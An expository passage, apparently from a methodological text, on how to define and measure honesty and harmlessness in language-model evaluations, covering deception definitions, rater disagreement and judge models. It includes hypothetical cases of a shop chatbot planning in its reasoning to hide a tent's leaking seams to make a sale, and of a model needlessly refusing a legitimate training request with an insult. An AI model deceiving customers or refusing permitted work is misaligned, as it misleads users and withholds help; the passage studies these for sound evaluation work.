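Ruth's definition is one of the admissible ones. To apply it, an evaluator needs a way to find out what a model believes. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates one with a question about which company developed the first commercial microprocessor. The evaluator asks the question plainly several times, then asks it again with a mention that the user is a loyal AMD customer. A model that always answers "Intel" is truthful, and one that always answers "AMD" has a false belief. If its answers vary without a pattern, it is guessing. If it answers "Intel" to the plain question but "AMD" to the loyal customer, it has probably contradicted its own belief. The method works only if the plain question reveals a stable belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that it often doesn't,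 because a change of context easily alters what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Under a third definition, honesty means having no intent to mislead. Wu and colleagues define deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. This covers silence as well as speech. Other researchers leave out intent because it is hard to establish in a machine. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies outputs as deceptive if they systematically induce or maintain false beliefs, whatever the reason. *AI Deception* (2025) also leaves out intent but adds the condition that the receiver's resulting actions benefit the AI system.

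People have long disputed whether human deception, too, should be defined by intent or by effect. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) recounts the objection that a purely effect-based definition includes people who mislead others by accident. It also introduces belief misalignment, a measure of deception that tracks human judgments of deceptive dialogue better than four earlier measures. This result supports admitting a definition based on beliefs if the purpose is to capture what ordinary people call deceptive, but it can't show whether a model meant to deceive anyone.

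Finally, honesty can mean that stated confidence matches knowledge. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, include this among their criteria for an honest assistant, along with accuracy. When the model claims 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. In general,

P(correct | stated confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

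Calibration is a property of many answers together, so an evaluator can't label a single answer as calibrated. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) gives a coarser version that applies to single answers, in which an honest model answers a question when it knows the answer and admits when it doesn't.

The same reply can be rated differently under different definitions. Suppose a customer asks an outdoor shop's chatbot whether a tent will keep out a night of rain. The product sheet says that the tent stayed dry for two hours in a test and that its seams leaked after five. The two-hour figure is a misprint, which is common in the shop's sheets, and the tent stayed dry for only one hour. The model replies that it is 90% sure the tent stayed dry for two hours in the test. It doesn't mention the seams, and its written reasoning contains a plan to leave them out so that the customer will buy the tent.

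If honesty means that statements match the world, the answer is dishonest because the figure is wrong. If it means that statements match the model's beliefs, the answer is honest, since the model gives the same figure when asked directly. If it means not intending to mislead, the answer is dishonest. If it means being well calibrated, the answer is an acceptable miss, provided that nine in ten of the figures the model gives with 90% confidence are right. Without the written reasoning, an evaluator might be unable to judge intent, but the customer would still be left with a false belief.

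### Four definitions of harmlessness

Askell and colleagues' first criterion for a harmless assistant is that it should not be offensive or discriminatory, either directly or through subtext or bias. They add that what counts as harmful, and how harmful it is, varies between people and cultures, so an evaluator who uses this definition has to specify whose sense of offence counts.

A different definition concerns practical help to a wrongdoer. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) scores the detail of harmful information separately from other breaches of policy, because a cautious-sounding answer can still contain useful instructions. The measure is

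A(t) = 100 × (answers that are not refusals and have specificity of at least t) / N,

where N is 520, the number of harmful requests in the test. A training method called NEST had the lowest rate at the main threshold, but two of the three methods it was compared with had lower rates at a stricter threshold. A small change in how much detail counts as harmful was enough to change which method looked best.

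Harm can also mean a breach of a stated policy, in which case what counts as harmful depends on the policy. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a change in OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse any request that came too close to asking for "advice or instructions". Under the new one, the test is whether the response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful action, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, which could have breached the old policy. Policies also differ in scope. The harmful categories that *SafeTuneBed* takes from an existing benchmark include malware and child abuse, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice.

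The remaining definition subtracts needless refusals. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. In it, Anthropic says that a model should never see an unhelpful response as automatically safe, since it may keep people from information or support that they need. Yuan and colleagues build a similar idea into training. Each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

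r = h × s.

A dangerous answer earns nothing however helpful it is, and a useless one earns little even if it is perfectly safe.

Suppose a hospital's training officer asks a model for a sample scam email to show staff. The model replies that it won't help with fraud and that anyone who falls for such emails is too stupid to work in a hospital.

The reply is harmful if harm means offence, but not if harm means giving practical help to a wrongdoer. Whether it breaches a policy depends on which policy the evaluator uses. OpenAI's graders check a response against the policy for the request's category, which here is wrongdoing, and the reply probably passes. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a set of models that screen text for safety, lists insults under unethical acts, so the reply fails under that policy. The reply also does badly under a definition that counts needless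 refusals, because the request was legitimate and the reply suggests no alternative.

### A form for specifying each definition

Each of these short descriptions leaves a lot unspecified. A form with the same fields for every definition reveals what is missing. The table shows the form completed for Ruth's definition of honesty and for an invented definition of harm as practical help.

| Field | Ruth's definition of honesty | Harm as practical help to a wrongdoer |
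|---|---|---|
| System | The chatbot as sold, with the developer's standard instructions | The same |
| Behaviour | A sincere assertion in the final answer | Instructions for committing a crime |
| Standard of comparison | The model's answer to the same question when asked directly, three times | What a beginner could find in ten minutes with a search engine |
| Population of prompts | Ordinary use, drawn at random from one month | 1,000 requests about crime, half with an innocent reason |
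| Pressure applied | None beyond what users apply themselves | The user claims a professional need |
| Threshold | One contradicted assertion | Enough detail to attempt one step of the crime |
| Raters | Two trained raters, with a third for ties | Two specialists in the type of crime |
| Aggregation | Share of all answers without a contradicted assertion | Share of all requests, including refused ones |

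The behaviour field needs the word "sincere" because Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view. A persuasive essay that a user asked for can contain false claims without being a lie. An evaluator who omits this distinction will wrongly count much of the fiction in novelists' chats as dishonest.

The method of aggregation can change the score a lot. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 600 are plainly honest, 150 are evasive and 250 are lies. Its honesty is 75% if evasions count as honest, 60% if they don't, and 71% if the evaluator leaves them out. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) counts evasions as honest in its headline score, but also reports the share of evasions. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* keeps refused requests in the denominator because models refuse different requests,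 so a rate based only on answered requests would compare the models on different questions.

A rate may also be the wrong quantity. In JCGM's example of a factory's waste water, the measurand could be the concentration of a pollutant at one moment or its total mass over a year. A model that gives one harmful answer in 100,000 has a low rate of harm, but if it gives a billion answers a year, 10,000 of them are harmful.

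### Why conditions belong in the definition

*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to treat the fields for prompts and pressure as part of the definition rather than as details of the test. It argues that honesty is a disposition, a stable property that concerns what a system would do under certain conditions. Fragility is the standard example. A wine glass on a shelf is fragile even though it isn't breaking, and measuring its fragility means finding the force at which it would break.

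In their notation, the evaluator estimates

p(v | π, θ),

the probability of a behaviour v given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. For a capability, such as arithmetic, the features that matter are those that make the task harder. For a tendency, such as honesty, they are those that change the incentives, for example a user who would be disappointed by the truth or a hint that nobody is monitoring. On this view, a model's honesty is a curve that shows how its behaviour changes with pressure.

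Suppose that without pressure, model A is honest in 98% of its answers and model B in 93%, and that under strong pressure A falls to 60% and B to 80%. If strong pressure occurs in 5% of ordinary conversations, A's overall rate is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 60 = 96.1%, and B's is 92.4%. A buyer who expects ordinary use should prefer A, while a buyer who expects to use the model in sales negotiations should prefer B. If the definition of honesty doesn't mention pressure, neither buyer can tell which model to choose.

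The form should also state how much reasoning the model may do, because *Think Before You Lie* (2026) found that models become more honest the longer they reason before answering. Task difficulty also matters. Wu and colleagues tested 16 models on logic puzzles, and for most of them both deception scores rose with difficulty. The form should also describe the system itself, including any safety filters. Voudouris and colleagues compare a model behind such filters to a fragile glass in a protective box, which makes the glass less likely to break but no less fragile.

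They go further and deny that an average over a benchmark measures a disposition at all. That seems right for an arbitrary collection of questions, but an average over a stated mix of conditions is a well-defined measurand, like the factory's yearly total, though it doesn't predict what happens when the mix changes. Their full programme is also hard to carry out today because, as they acknowledge, nobody knows which features of a situation lead models to deceive. Pressure on a model has no unit corresponding to the newton, so for now evaluators have to describe it in words and attach the prompts.

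Their own example shows how easily a specification can fail to match the property it is meant to measure. They set out to measure whether a system gives honest answers under pressure, but the behaviour they specify is whether it gives "disallowed procedural advice". A model can give such advice honestly, so the example measures a kind of harmlessness. They would have noticed the mismatch if they had filled in the behaviour field first and checked it against the name of the property.

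### Admitting and excluding definitions

With the forms filled in, the evaluator can decide which definitions to keep. Five rules cover most cases.

1. The definition suits the stated purpose, so that a person making the decision would have a reason to care about its result.
2. Two teams that work from the form alone get rates that differ by much less than the target uncertainty, apart from sampling.
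3. The definition gives the right verdict on a set of clear cases that everyone agreed on beforehand.
4. Evaluators can apply it with evidence that they can actually obtain.
5. Some informed person or group defends it for this purpose, with reasons that don't depend on how any model scores.

The clear cases narrow the admissible definitions considerably. For example, they rule out defining harmlessness by the refusal phrases in *SafeTuneBed*, because a polite recipe for poison is harmful on any reading. The clear cases should also include a model that never says anything. *Truthful AI* points out that such a model meets the logical definitions of truthfulness and honesty, so an evaluator who uses either definition should also report how often the model gives a real answer.

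*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that when researchers can't tell what a model assesses to be true, honesty is "operationally undefined". If the belief-based definition otherwise belongs on the list, it is better to keep it for such a model, despite the rule about evidence, and report that no value could be obtained. Otherwise, as *Truthful AI* warns, a developer could escape an honesty standard by building a system that is hard to interpret.

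The evaluator shouldn't apply these rules alone. JCGM notes that regulations, laws and contracts can specify a measurand, which leaves the choice to people with the authority to make it. Askell and colleagues say that those who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define its alignment. That is reasonable for a company's internal targets. For a published score, the person who will act on the result should state the purpose, and a panel that includes people who would suffer from a wrong decision should vote on the definitions. For a medical chatbot, the panel should include patients as well as doctors. The developer knows the system best, so it can propose definitions and point out errors, but it shouldn't vote. Panels can still be unrepresentative, so the report should list the members and any definition that a minority wanted to include.

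### How a developer could bend the list

A developer that controls the list can narrow it with a rule that sounds neutral. Suppose it admits only definitions that at least ten benchmarks use. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks for deception and found that all test fabrication, the production of false content. Only nine (18%) test omission, and three touch on statements that are true but misleading. The rule would therefore exclude Omar's definition and leave only those that concern false statements. If the model scores 94% by Ruth's definition, 83% by Omar's and 98% for not inventing facts, the range of its scores shrinks from 83–98% to 94–98%.

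A developer with a poor model could instead pad the list with a definition on which every claim without a cited source is dishonest. If its model and all its competitors score between 10% and 30% by that definition, every model's range becomes so wide that the models look alike. Adding near-duplicate definitions distorts an average, though it doesn't widen the range. The mean of Ruth's and Omar's scores is 88.5%. If the developer adds four versions of "doesn't invent facts" that each give 96%, the mean rises to 93.5%.

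A developer can also leave the list alone and adjust the forms. It could test its model with a long reasoning time and then sell it with a short one. If it measures harm by its own policy, it can improve the score by rewriting the policy, even if it has good reasons for the change, as OpenAI did. Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", where "controversial" means that the harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement. A developer can lower its model's harm rate by counting the controversial answers as safe.

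The best protection is to publish the forms, including the date of every policy they cite, before anyone sees the scores. Voudouris and colleagues similarly recommend that evaluators define the features of the test situation independently of how the system performs. Evaluators should also publish the list of rejected definitions, with a reason for each. Outsiders can then score the same answers under a rejected definition and see whether leaving it out changed the result.

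### When to report two properties

Some definitions pass every rule and still shouldn't share a range. The simplest test is to ask what people would do about a bad score. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes workers trying to provoke harmful responses, which could be either toxic language or help with a plan such as a bank robbery. A company would fix rudeness by changing the model's tone, but to stop the model from helping bank robbers, it has to restrict what the model explains. A single harmlessness score doesn't show which change is needed, so offensive language and help with harmful plans should be two properties.

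The same applies to the judge prompt in *CultureConverse* (2026), a test of culturally appropriate assistance in East and Southeast Asia. The judge model gives a single honesty score from 1 to 5 that covers truthfulness, calibration and non-deception. A score of 2 could mean that the tested model overclaimed or that it misled the user. The judge also has to list false claims and deceptive patterns separately, so its output already contains the information needed for separate scores.

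Results under definitions that combine harm with needless refusals should also be reported as two numbers. If helpfulness and safety are multiplied, an answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety gets 0.45, the same as one that scores 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.9 for safety. Yuan and colleagues multiply the two scores for training, which requires a single reward, but report them separately in evaluation.

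By contrast, two definitions of practical help that differ only in how much detail counts as harmful belong in one range, because the remedy for a poor score is the same under either. Definitions based on intent and on effect are harder to classify. A model that misleads people by accident may need better information, while one that does so on purpose may need different training, which suggests that the definitions describe two properties. But a customer misled into buying a leaking tent suffers the same harm in both cases, so a consumer agency could treat them as two versions of one property.

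## Collecting labels when more than one is correct

Once the definitions are written down, evaluators usually ask several raters to give each answer one label, then keep the most common one as the gold label, which they treat as correct. If three of five raters call an answer harmful, the dataset records "harmful", just as it would if all five had agreed. This does no damage if the two dissenters made mistakes, but if they read the instructions in a different and reasonable way, the majority vote discards a correct label.

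### Human ratings as a measuring instrument

*Metrology for AI* (Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2019) applied the VIM's terms to WS353, a benchmark of 353 pairs of English words. Between 13 and 16 people rated the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10. A word-similarity program's score on WS353 is the correlation between its ranking of the pairs and the ranking by average human rating. A score of 1 means the two rankings are the same.

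Individual ratings varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points for the typical pair. Ratings for "precedent" and "antecedent" ran from 0 to 9.5, averaging 6.04. When Welty and colleagues repeated the survey with 50 new raters and the original guidelines, the typical standard deviation rose to 2.06. Some averages changed too. The average for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, probably because fewer of the later raters connected the two.

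They also estimated the benchmark's resolution, the smallest difference it can reliably detect. For 200 comparisons, they showed raters two word pairs and asked which pair was more similar, or whether both were equally similar. The answers matched the original averages 95% of the time only when the averages differed by at least 1.8 points. About 46% of all comparisons between pairs in WS353 involve a smaller difference, which makes much of the ranking unreliable.

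Four published systems had scored between 0.739 and 0.841 on WS353. Welty and colleagues compared each system with the 13 raters individually instead of with their average. The systems' mean correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.56, with a standard deviation of more than 0.1 between raters. Tests on every pair of systems gave p-values from 0.19 to 0.72, so they concluded that the benchmark could not distinguish the four systems.

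That conclusion is probably too strong. The published figures match a test that assumes each system had different raters, although the same 13 people were used for all four. A paired test would check whether most raters agree better with one system than with another, and might well find a difference. The four systems also kept the same order in two reruns of the survey, which would be unlikely if only noise separated them. However, their scores changed more between surveys than between systems. The worst system scored 0.739 with the original ratings and the best scored 0.670 with those from the second rerun, so systems can only be compared fairly using the same ratings.

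The average of many ratings is not a true value, though researchers often use it as one. Averaging 13 ratings with a standard deviation of 1.7 gives a standard uncertainty of 1.7/√13, or about 0.5 points. If the raters of "precedent" and "antecedent" differed only through carelessness, their average would be close to the rating they would all give after some thought. But if some took "similar" to mean "having the same meaning" and others "belonging to the same topic", their average of 6.04 lies between two answers and is correct for neither meaning. More raters would only give a more precise average of the two answers.

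Even when raters' answers have a small spread, other people might reasonably answer differently. Apart from a control item that paired "tiger" with itself, raters agreed most about "king" and "cabbage", which they also rated least similar. But Welty and colleagues point out that readers of Lewis Carroll or O. Henry would find the two words closely related.

### The valid response set

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) gives an example closer to harmlessness. A rater has to decide whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory toward a person or group. An American may recognize an affectionate name for fans of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, and answer "no". A Dutch rater may know the word as a slur from the Second World War and answer "yes". Neither has made a mistake, because the instructions don't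 specify who is speaking or where.

An item's valid response set contains every label that is correct under at least one reasonable reading of the instructions. The set is {yes, no} for the sentence about William, and {yes} for a recipe for poison with the question "is this harmful?" An item is determinate if its set contains one label and indeterminate if it contains more.

Context can make some items determinate. If the rater learns that William is wearing a Packers shirt in Wisconsin, "no" is the only correct answer. Context doesn't help with vague cases, such as the borderline answers about locks. A fixed list of derogatory words would make every item determinate, but it could be as poor a measure as the list of refusal phrases in *SafeTuneBed*. Guerdan and colleagues say that dropping all the indeterminate items isn't a solution either, because many people regard judgments about safety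 and harm as inherently subjective.

A label is reasonable, and belongs in the set, if at least one definition on the list of admissible definitions gives that label when someone applies it carefully. One rater's choice of a label doesn't make it valid, but a label that only 2% of raters choose may still be correct, as "yes" would be if only one of 50 raters were Dutch. If raters defend a label with a reading that isn't on the list, the panel that chose the definitions should decide whether to add that reading.

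### Forced choices and response sets

Raters can report more than one valid label only if the question allows it. A forced-choice question asks for one label, while a response-set question asks for every label that could reasonably apply. A rater who thinks the sentence about William could be taken either way can choose both labels in a response-set question.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, model how the two kinds of answer are related. For one item *i*, the shares of raters who choose each label under forced choice are

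**O**ᵢ = **F**ᵢ(**E**ᵢ**θ**ᵢ*).

Here **θ**ᵢ* lists the share of raters who would choose each response set if they worked carefully, so it represents their actual readings. **E**ᵢ is a table of the probabilities that a rater whose careful answer is one response set mistakenly reports another. **F**ᵢ is a table of the probabilities that a rater who has reported a given set picks each label when they must choose only one. **O**ᵢ is the result, which is all that most datasets record.

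Suppose that on careful reading, 20% of raters would call an answer harmful, 50% would call it harmless and 30% would accept either label. One in ten of those who would call it harmless overlooks a sentence and reports "harmful" instead. If raters can report every label they accept, 25% report only "harmful", 45% report only "harmless" and 30% report both. If they must choose one label and the last group splits evenly, 40% of all raters answer "harmful". If nine in ten of that group give the model the benefit of the doubt and choose "harmless", the share falls to 28%. The share of "harmful" labels differs by 12 points between these two cases, even though the raters' readings and mistakes are the same.

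Forced choices are not enough to determine raters' response sets (the labels each rater finds reasonable), even when raters make no mistakes. A result of 40% "harmful" and 60% "harmless" could come from raters who all accept exactly one label, or from a group in which 10% accept only "harmful", 30% accept only "harmless" and 60% accept both and toss a coin. In the first group, 40% find "harmful" reasonable; in the second, 70% do. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if there is one option for every possible set. With two labels, a third option is enough, provided the instructions say to choose it whenever both labels are reasonable. An option that just says "maybe" would also attract raters who haven't made up their minds. With three labels there are seven possible sets, so it is simpler to let raters tick several boxes.

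The difference matters when evaluators choose a judge model, because they usually pick the one that agrees most often with human gold labels. For example, a set of 100 comments might contain 60 that are harmless, 20 that are toxic and 20 that are toxic on only one of two reasonable readings. Human raters, forced to choose one label, mark the last 20 as harmless. Judge A does the same, but also marks two of the clearly toxic comments as harmless. Judge B marks all 40 toxic and ambiguous comments as toxic. A agrees with the gold labels on 98% of the comments and B on 80%. But a moderator who wants to remove anything that is toxic on a reasonable reading should use B, which is right about all 100 comments, while A is right about 78.

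In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models, Guerdan and colleagues found that the judge with the best forced-choice agreement could perform as much as 31% worse than the one their method selected. This figure depends partly on simulation, because the datasets contained only forced choices by people. The researchers had to assume how often a rater who had rejected a label would also have found it reasonable. They varied this assumption over the range they observed in the judge models, from which they could collect both forced choices and all the labels judged reasonable. Selecting judges by forced-choice agreement worked worst when people and models resolved doubtful items differently.

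Their method compares, for each label, the share of people and the share of the judge's repeated answers that include it in the response set. The distance for one item is the sum of the squared differences,

d = Σₖ(Ωₖᴶ − Ωₖᴴ)²,

where Ωₖ is the share of response sets that contain label *k*, and J and H stand for the judge and the human raters. Take the two groups that both gave 40% "harmful" under forced choice, and suppose that the judge answers like the first and people like the second. The judge's shares are 0.4 for "harmful" and 0.6 for "harmless", and the human shares are 0.7 and 0.9. The distance is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, although a comparison of forced choices would show perfect agreement.

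Response sets take raters more thought and so cost more. For an existing dataset, it may be enough to ask raters both kinds of question about a small part, such as the 100 items used in the experiments, and estimate **F** from their answers. This assumes that all raters resolve a given doubtful item in the same way, apart from chance. That is questionable for harm, because a cautious rater will tend to choose "harmful" and a permissive one "harmless". The estimate is therefore valid only for raters similar to those who answered both kinds of question. The method also works only for questions with a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply to a score from 1 to 100.

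### Bounds on a classifier's accuracy

An evaluator often has only gold labels and some idea of how many items are indeterminate. This is still enough to put an upper limit on the accuracy of a classifier, such as a judge model that sorts answers into "harmless", "mildly harmful", "harmful" and "extremely harmful". Accuracy here means how often the classifier's label belongs to the valid response set.

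Suppose that its label matches the gold label for 800 of 1,000 answers, and that 150 of the answers have several correct labels. Assume also that every gold label is one of the correct ones. The 800 matches are then all correct. Of the 200 misses, some unknown number *h* are correct as well, because the classifier chose a valid label that was not the gold one. The accuracy is

A = (800 + h)/1,000.

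A miss can be correct only if its item is indeterminate, so *h* can't exceed 150. *h* could be zero if the classifier matched the gold label on all 150 indeterminate items or chose an invalid label whenever it didn't. The accuracy therefore lies between 0.80 and 0.95.

If the evaluator also knows which answers are indeterminate, the range narrows. Suppose 60 of the 200 misses are on items with indeterminate answers. The other 140 are definitely wrong, so *h* is at most 60 and the accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.86. If there are only two labels, such as "harmful" and "harmless", the accuracy is exactly 0.86, because both labels are correct for each of those 60 items.

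Guerdan and colleagues (2024) describe the same two calculations. Their prevalence bound uses only the proportion of indeterminate items, and their partition bound uses a division of the items into determinate and indeterminate ones. In their simulation, as in this example, agreement with gold labels underestimates accuracy, the gap grows as more items are indeterminate, and the partition bound is much narrower than the prevalence bound.

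Each bound depends on information that can be wrong. An evaluator might estimate the 15% from a random sample of 200 answers, 30 of which have several correct labels. The standard uncertainty is then √(0.15 × 0.85/200), or about 2.5 percentage points. With a coverage factor of 2, the proportion could be as high as 20%. All 200 misses could then be correct, which would raise the upper bound from 0.95 to 1.00.

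Guerdan and colleagues suggest sorting the items by how much the raters agree and treating those below some level of agreement as indeterminate. This would not catch the sentence about William if all the raters were American. If ten of the 140 supposedly certain misses were on indeterminate items that the sorting did not catch, the upper bound would rise from 0.86 to 0.87. The lower bound would fall to 0.78 if 20 of the 800 matches were with gold labels that no reasonable reading supports, because the classifier would be wrong on those items.

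### Whether accepting any reasonable label is too lenient

A developer could raise its classifier's score on this measure of accuracy by making the instructions vaguer. If the instructions are so loose that every label is reasonable, every classifier scores 100%. Evaluators should therefore report the proportion of indeterminate items alongside the accuracy. An accuracy of 95% is a much better result when 5% of the items are indeterminate than when half are.

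A less obvious problem is that a classifier can switch between definitions from item to item. Suppose the 1,000 answers are labelled only "harmful" or "harmless", and the classifier is right on 710 of the 850 determinate answers. Suppose also that a strict definition makes all 150 indeterminate answers harmful, a lax one makes them all harmless, and both definitions are admissible. A classifier that labels these 150 answers at random might call 75 of them harmful. Its accuracy would then be 86% if any admissible label counts as correct, but only 78.5% under either definition applied consistently.

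Another classifier might follow the strict definition for all 150. It also scores 86% if any reasonable label counts, but its accuracy is 86% under the strict definition and 71% under the lax one. Anyone who wants the strict definition applied should prefer this classifier to the coin tosser, but the two score the same on the lenient measure. Scoring against the gold labels doesn't reliably separate them either, because majority votes can match the strict definition on one answer and the lax one on the next.

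So the valid response set works well for deciding whether a particular label is a mistake, but less well for scoring a classifier. For a score, the evaluator should keep each definition's labels in a separate column and calculate the accuracy for each column. The evaluator can later use the same columns to find the range of a model's harm rate when each definition is applied throughout. If the evaluator has response sets but can't assign them to definitions, using the squared distance partly solves the problem. It compares how often people and the judge accept each label, so a judge that accepts only one label where people accept both scores worse.

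The lenient measure is still better than the gold label for deciding whether to fire a rater or retrain a judge. If a developer bases these decisions on disagreement with the majority, a Dutch rater who objects to "Cheesehead" counts as unreliable. Checking the rater's label against the valid set prevents this.

### Judge models and ambiguous rubrics

Judge models now do much of the labelling, and they usually return one label with a confident explanation. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that this hides a choice between interpretations. They use "ambiguity collapse" to describe a model settling on one of a term's several legitimate interpretations without the deliberation and dispute by which people normally settle such questions. One of their examples is OpenAI's rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers, which refers to "legitimate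 viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". People from different political traditions understand these phrases differently. The judge has to adopt some interpretation to give a score, and readers of the score don't learn which one it used.

More detailed rubrics can remove ambiguity, but borderline cases will remain, and the judge will label those too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also doubt that agreement between judges is a good sign. They cite an experiment in which several models applied Anthropic's written principles and disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what benefits humanity. They argue that full agreement might have been worse, because it would have suggested that only one answer was possible.

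When a form forces human raters to choose, they also resolve ambiguous questions without recording the ambiguity. But different raters resolve them differently, so the evaluator can tell from their disagreement that something is wrong. A single judge model, however, may apply the same interpretation to every answer. For the model with 60 borderline answers in 1,000, a lax judge gives a harm rate of 4% and a strict one gives 10%, and neither result shows that the other was possible.

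Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't measure how often this happens in evaluations. Settling on one meaning isn't always wrong. An evaluator who publishes a definition and tells the judge to follow it has made the choice openly, and other people can object to it. The problem arises when the rubric doesn't specify a meaning but the report presents the result as if the rubric had.

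One way to find such cases is to give the judge several paraphrases of the same policy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a proposal for content moderation in which any item that gets inconsistent verdicts goes to the people who write the policy. However, some inconsistency is noise unrelated to the rubric. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that judge models often give different scores when they rate the same text again.

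The evaluator should therefore also repeat the original wording. Suppose a judge calls an answer harmful in 19 of 20 runs with the original wording, but in only 10 of 20 runs with different paraphrases. The wording matters, and someone should check whether the paraphrases suggest different readings or whether one of them has accidentally changed the policy. If the judge says "harmful" in about half of the runs with both methods, the answer may be borderline or the judge may be unreliable, and people have to review it. Constant verdicts prove little, since the judge may apply the same unstated reading to every paraphrase.

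When the admissible definitions are already written down, it is better to run the judge separately with each one. The judge then doesn't have to choose between them, and each definition's results go in a separate column. For borderline cases within a definition, the evaluator can ask the judge for a response set.

### A probability for each label

Metrologists have begun to develop their own method for uncertain labels. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose that a classifier should return a probability for each class instead of a single class. They apply this to recognizing types of land cover from satellite data and to detecting an irregular heartbeat with a wearable sensor. The probabilities can enter later calculations, and a single number can summarize them. One such number is the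 normalized entropy

H = −Σₖ pₖ log_K pₖ,

where pₖ is the probability of class *k* and K is the number of classes. It is 0 when one class is certain and 1 when all are equally likely. For two classes with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, it is about 0.47.

This gives the evaluator a standard way to report doubt about a label and carry it into a rate. However, it assumes that each item has one true class, which the distribution is meant to capture. A patient either has an irregular heartbeat or doesn't, and a probability of 0.5 means that the sensor data don't show which. For the sentence about William, 0.5 would suggest that further evidence could reveal the right label. If both labels are correct, "yes" and "no" are each valid with probability 1. These add up to 2, but the framework's probabilities must add up to 1.

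The framework still applies if each class is a response set. An evaluator who is certain that both labels are correct gives the set {yes, no} a probability of 1, and the entropy is 0. If the evaluator suspects that the Dutch reading is out of date, the probabilities might be 0.7 for {yes, no} and 0.3 for {no}. The entropy then measures doubt about which labels are valid, and having two valid labels does not in itself increase it.

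### Telling mistakes from differences of reading

The evaluator needs to know which disagreements between raters are mistakes. Taking the majority vote counts every dissenting label as a mistake, while accepting every label that some rater chose keeps any mistakes in the data. The evaluator can do better by collecting a little more evidence about the answers on which raters disagree.

| Check | If the rater made a mistake | If the rater has a different reading |
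|---|---|---|
| The rater labels the answer again two weeks later | The label often changes | The label usually stays the same |
| The rater sees the passage that others relied on | The rater corrects the label | The rater keeps it and gives a reason |
| The evaluator compares the rater's labels on similar answers | The dissents are scattered | The rater dissents on the same kind of answer |
| Someone else applies the rater's stated reading | The label is hard to reproduce | The other person arrives at the same label |

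No single check can settle whether a rater has misunderstood the guidelines or reasonably interprets them differently. A rater who has misunderstood a page of the guidelines will still repeat the same label after two weeks and dissent on the same kind of answer. If asked for a reason, this rater will give one that contradicts the written definition, while a rater with a reasonable alternative interpretation can point to words in the instructions that allow it.

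Control items, which have only one reasonable label, show how many mistakes to expect. WS353 included "tiger" paired with itself for this purpose. Suppose each of five raters mislabels 2% of the control items. If they make mistakes independently, the probability that all five label a clear answer correctly is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%. Mistakes alone would therefore make the raters disagree on roughly 9.6% of clear answers.

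In fact they split on 150 of the 1,000. If *x* answers are open to different readings, and raters always split on those, then

0.096 × (1,000 − x) + x = 150,

which gives *x* ≈ 60. The other 90 or so disagreements are probably mistakes. Clear answers in real use may be harder than control items, for example because they are longer, in which case the raters make more mistakes and *x* is smaller.

The calculation estimates how many answers are open to different readings, and the checks in the table show which ones they are. Patterns among the dissenters are especially useful. If two raters each mislabel 2% of clear answers, and their mistakes are independent, they should both mislabel only 0.04% of them. If the same two people dissent together on 25 answers, all about drugs, carelessness is not a plausible explanation. They may share a moral view or have missed the same instruction, so the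 evaluator should ask them why they dissented.

Suppose the checks confirm the estimate. For 90 of the disputed answers, the dissenters correct themselves or can't give a reason that fits the instructions, and the evaluator records a single label. For the remaining 60, the evaluator records the label under each admissible definition, with the raters' reasons. The original labels should also stay in the dataset so that others can repeat the analysis.

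Mistakes and differences in interpretation also need different remedies. If raters keep missing a warning at the end of long answers, the evaluator should change the guidelines or the layout. But Welty and colleagues warn against adjusting guidelines just to raise agreement between raters, because this can hide causes of disagreement that should stay visible. For example, a new rule that advice about drugs is always harmless would make the raters unanimous on those 25 answers, but it would also remove a definition from the list without a decision by the panel.

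The 850 answers on which all five raters agreed also need checking, because people with similar backgrounds may interpret an answer the same way. The evaluator can draw 100 of them at random and ask people from other countries, professions and age groups whether another label would be reasonable. If they find a second valid label for two of the 100, about 17 of the 850 probably have one. The evaluator found 60 such answers through disagreement, so another 17 would raise the total by more than a quarter.

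## Testing whether the definitions describe one property

With the labels for each definition in a separate column, an evaluator can calculate each model's rate under each definition. A model's lowest and highest rates form a range, but the range is only informative if the definitions are versions of one property. For example, if "size" could mean either height in centimetres or weight in pounds, a man who is 175 cm tall and weighs 150 pounds would have a size of 150–175. Both figures are correct, but the range between them doesn't describe any property of the man.

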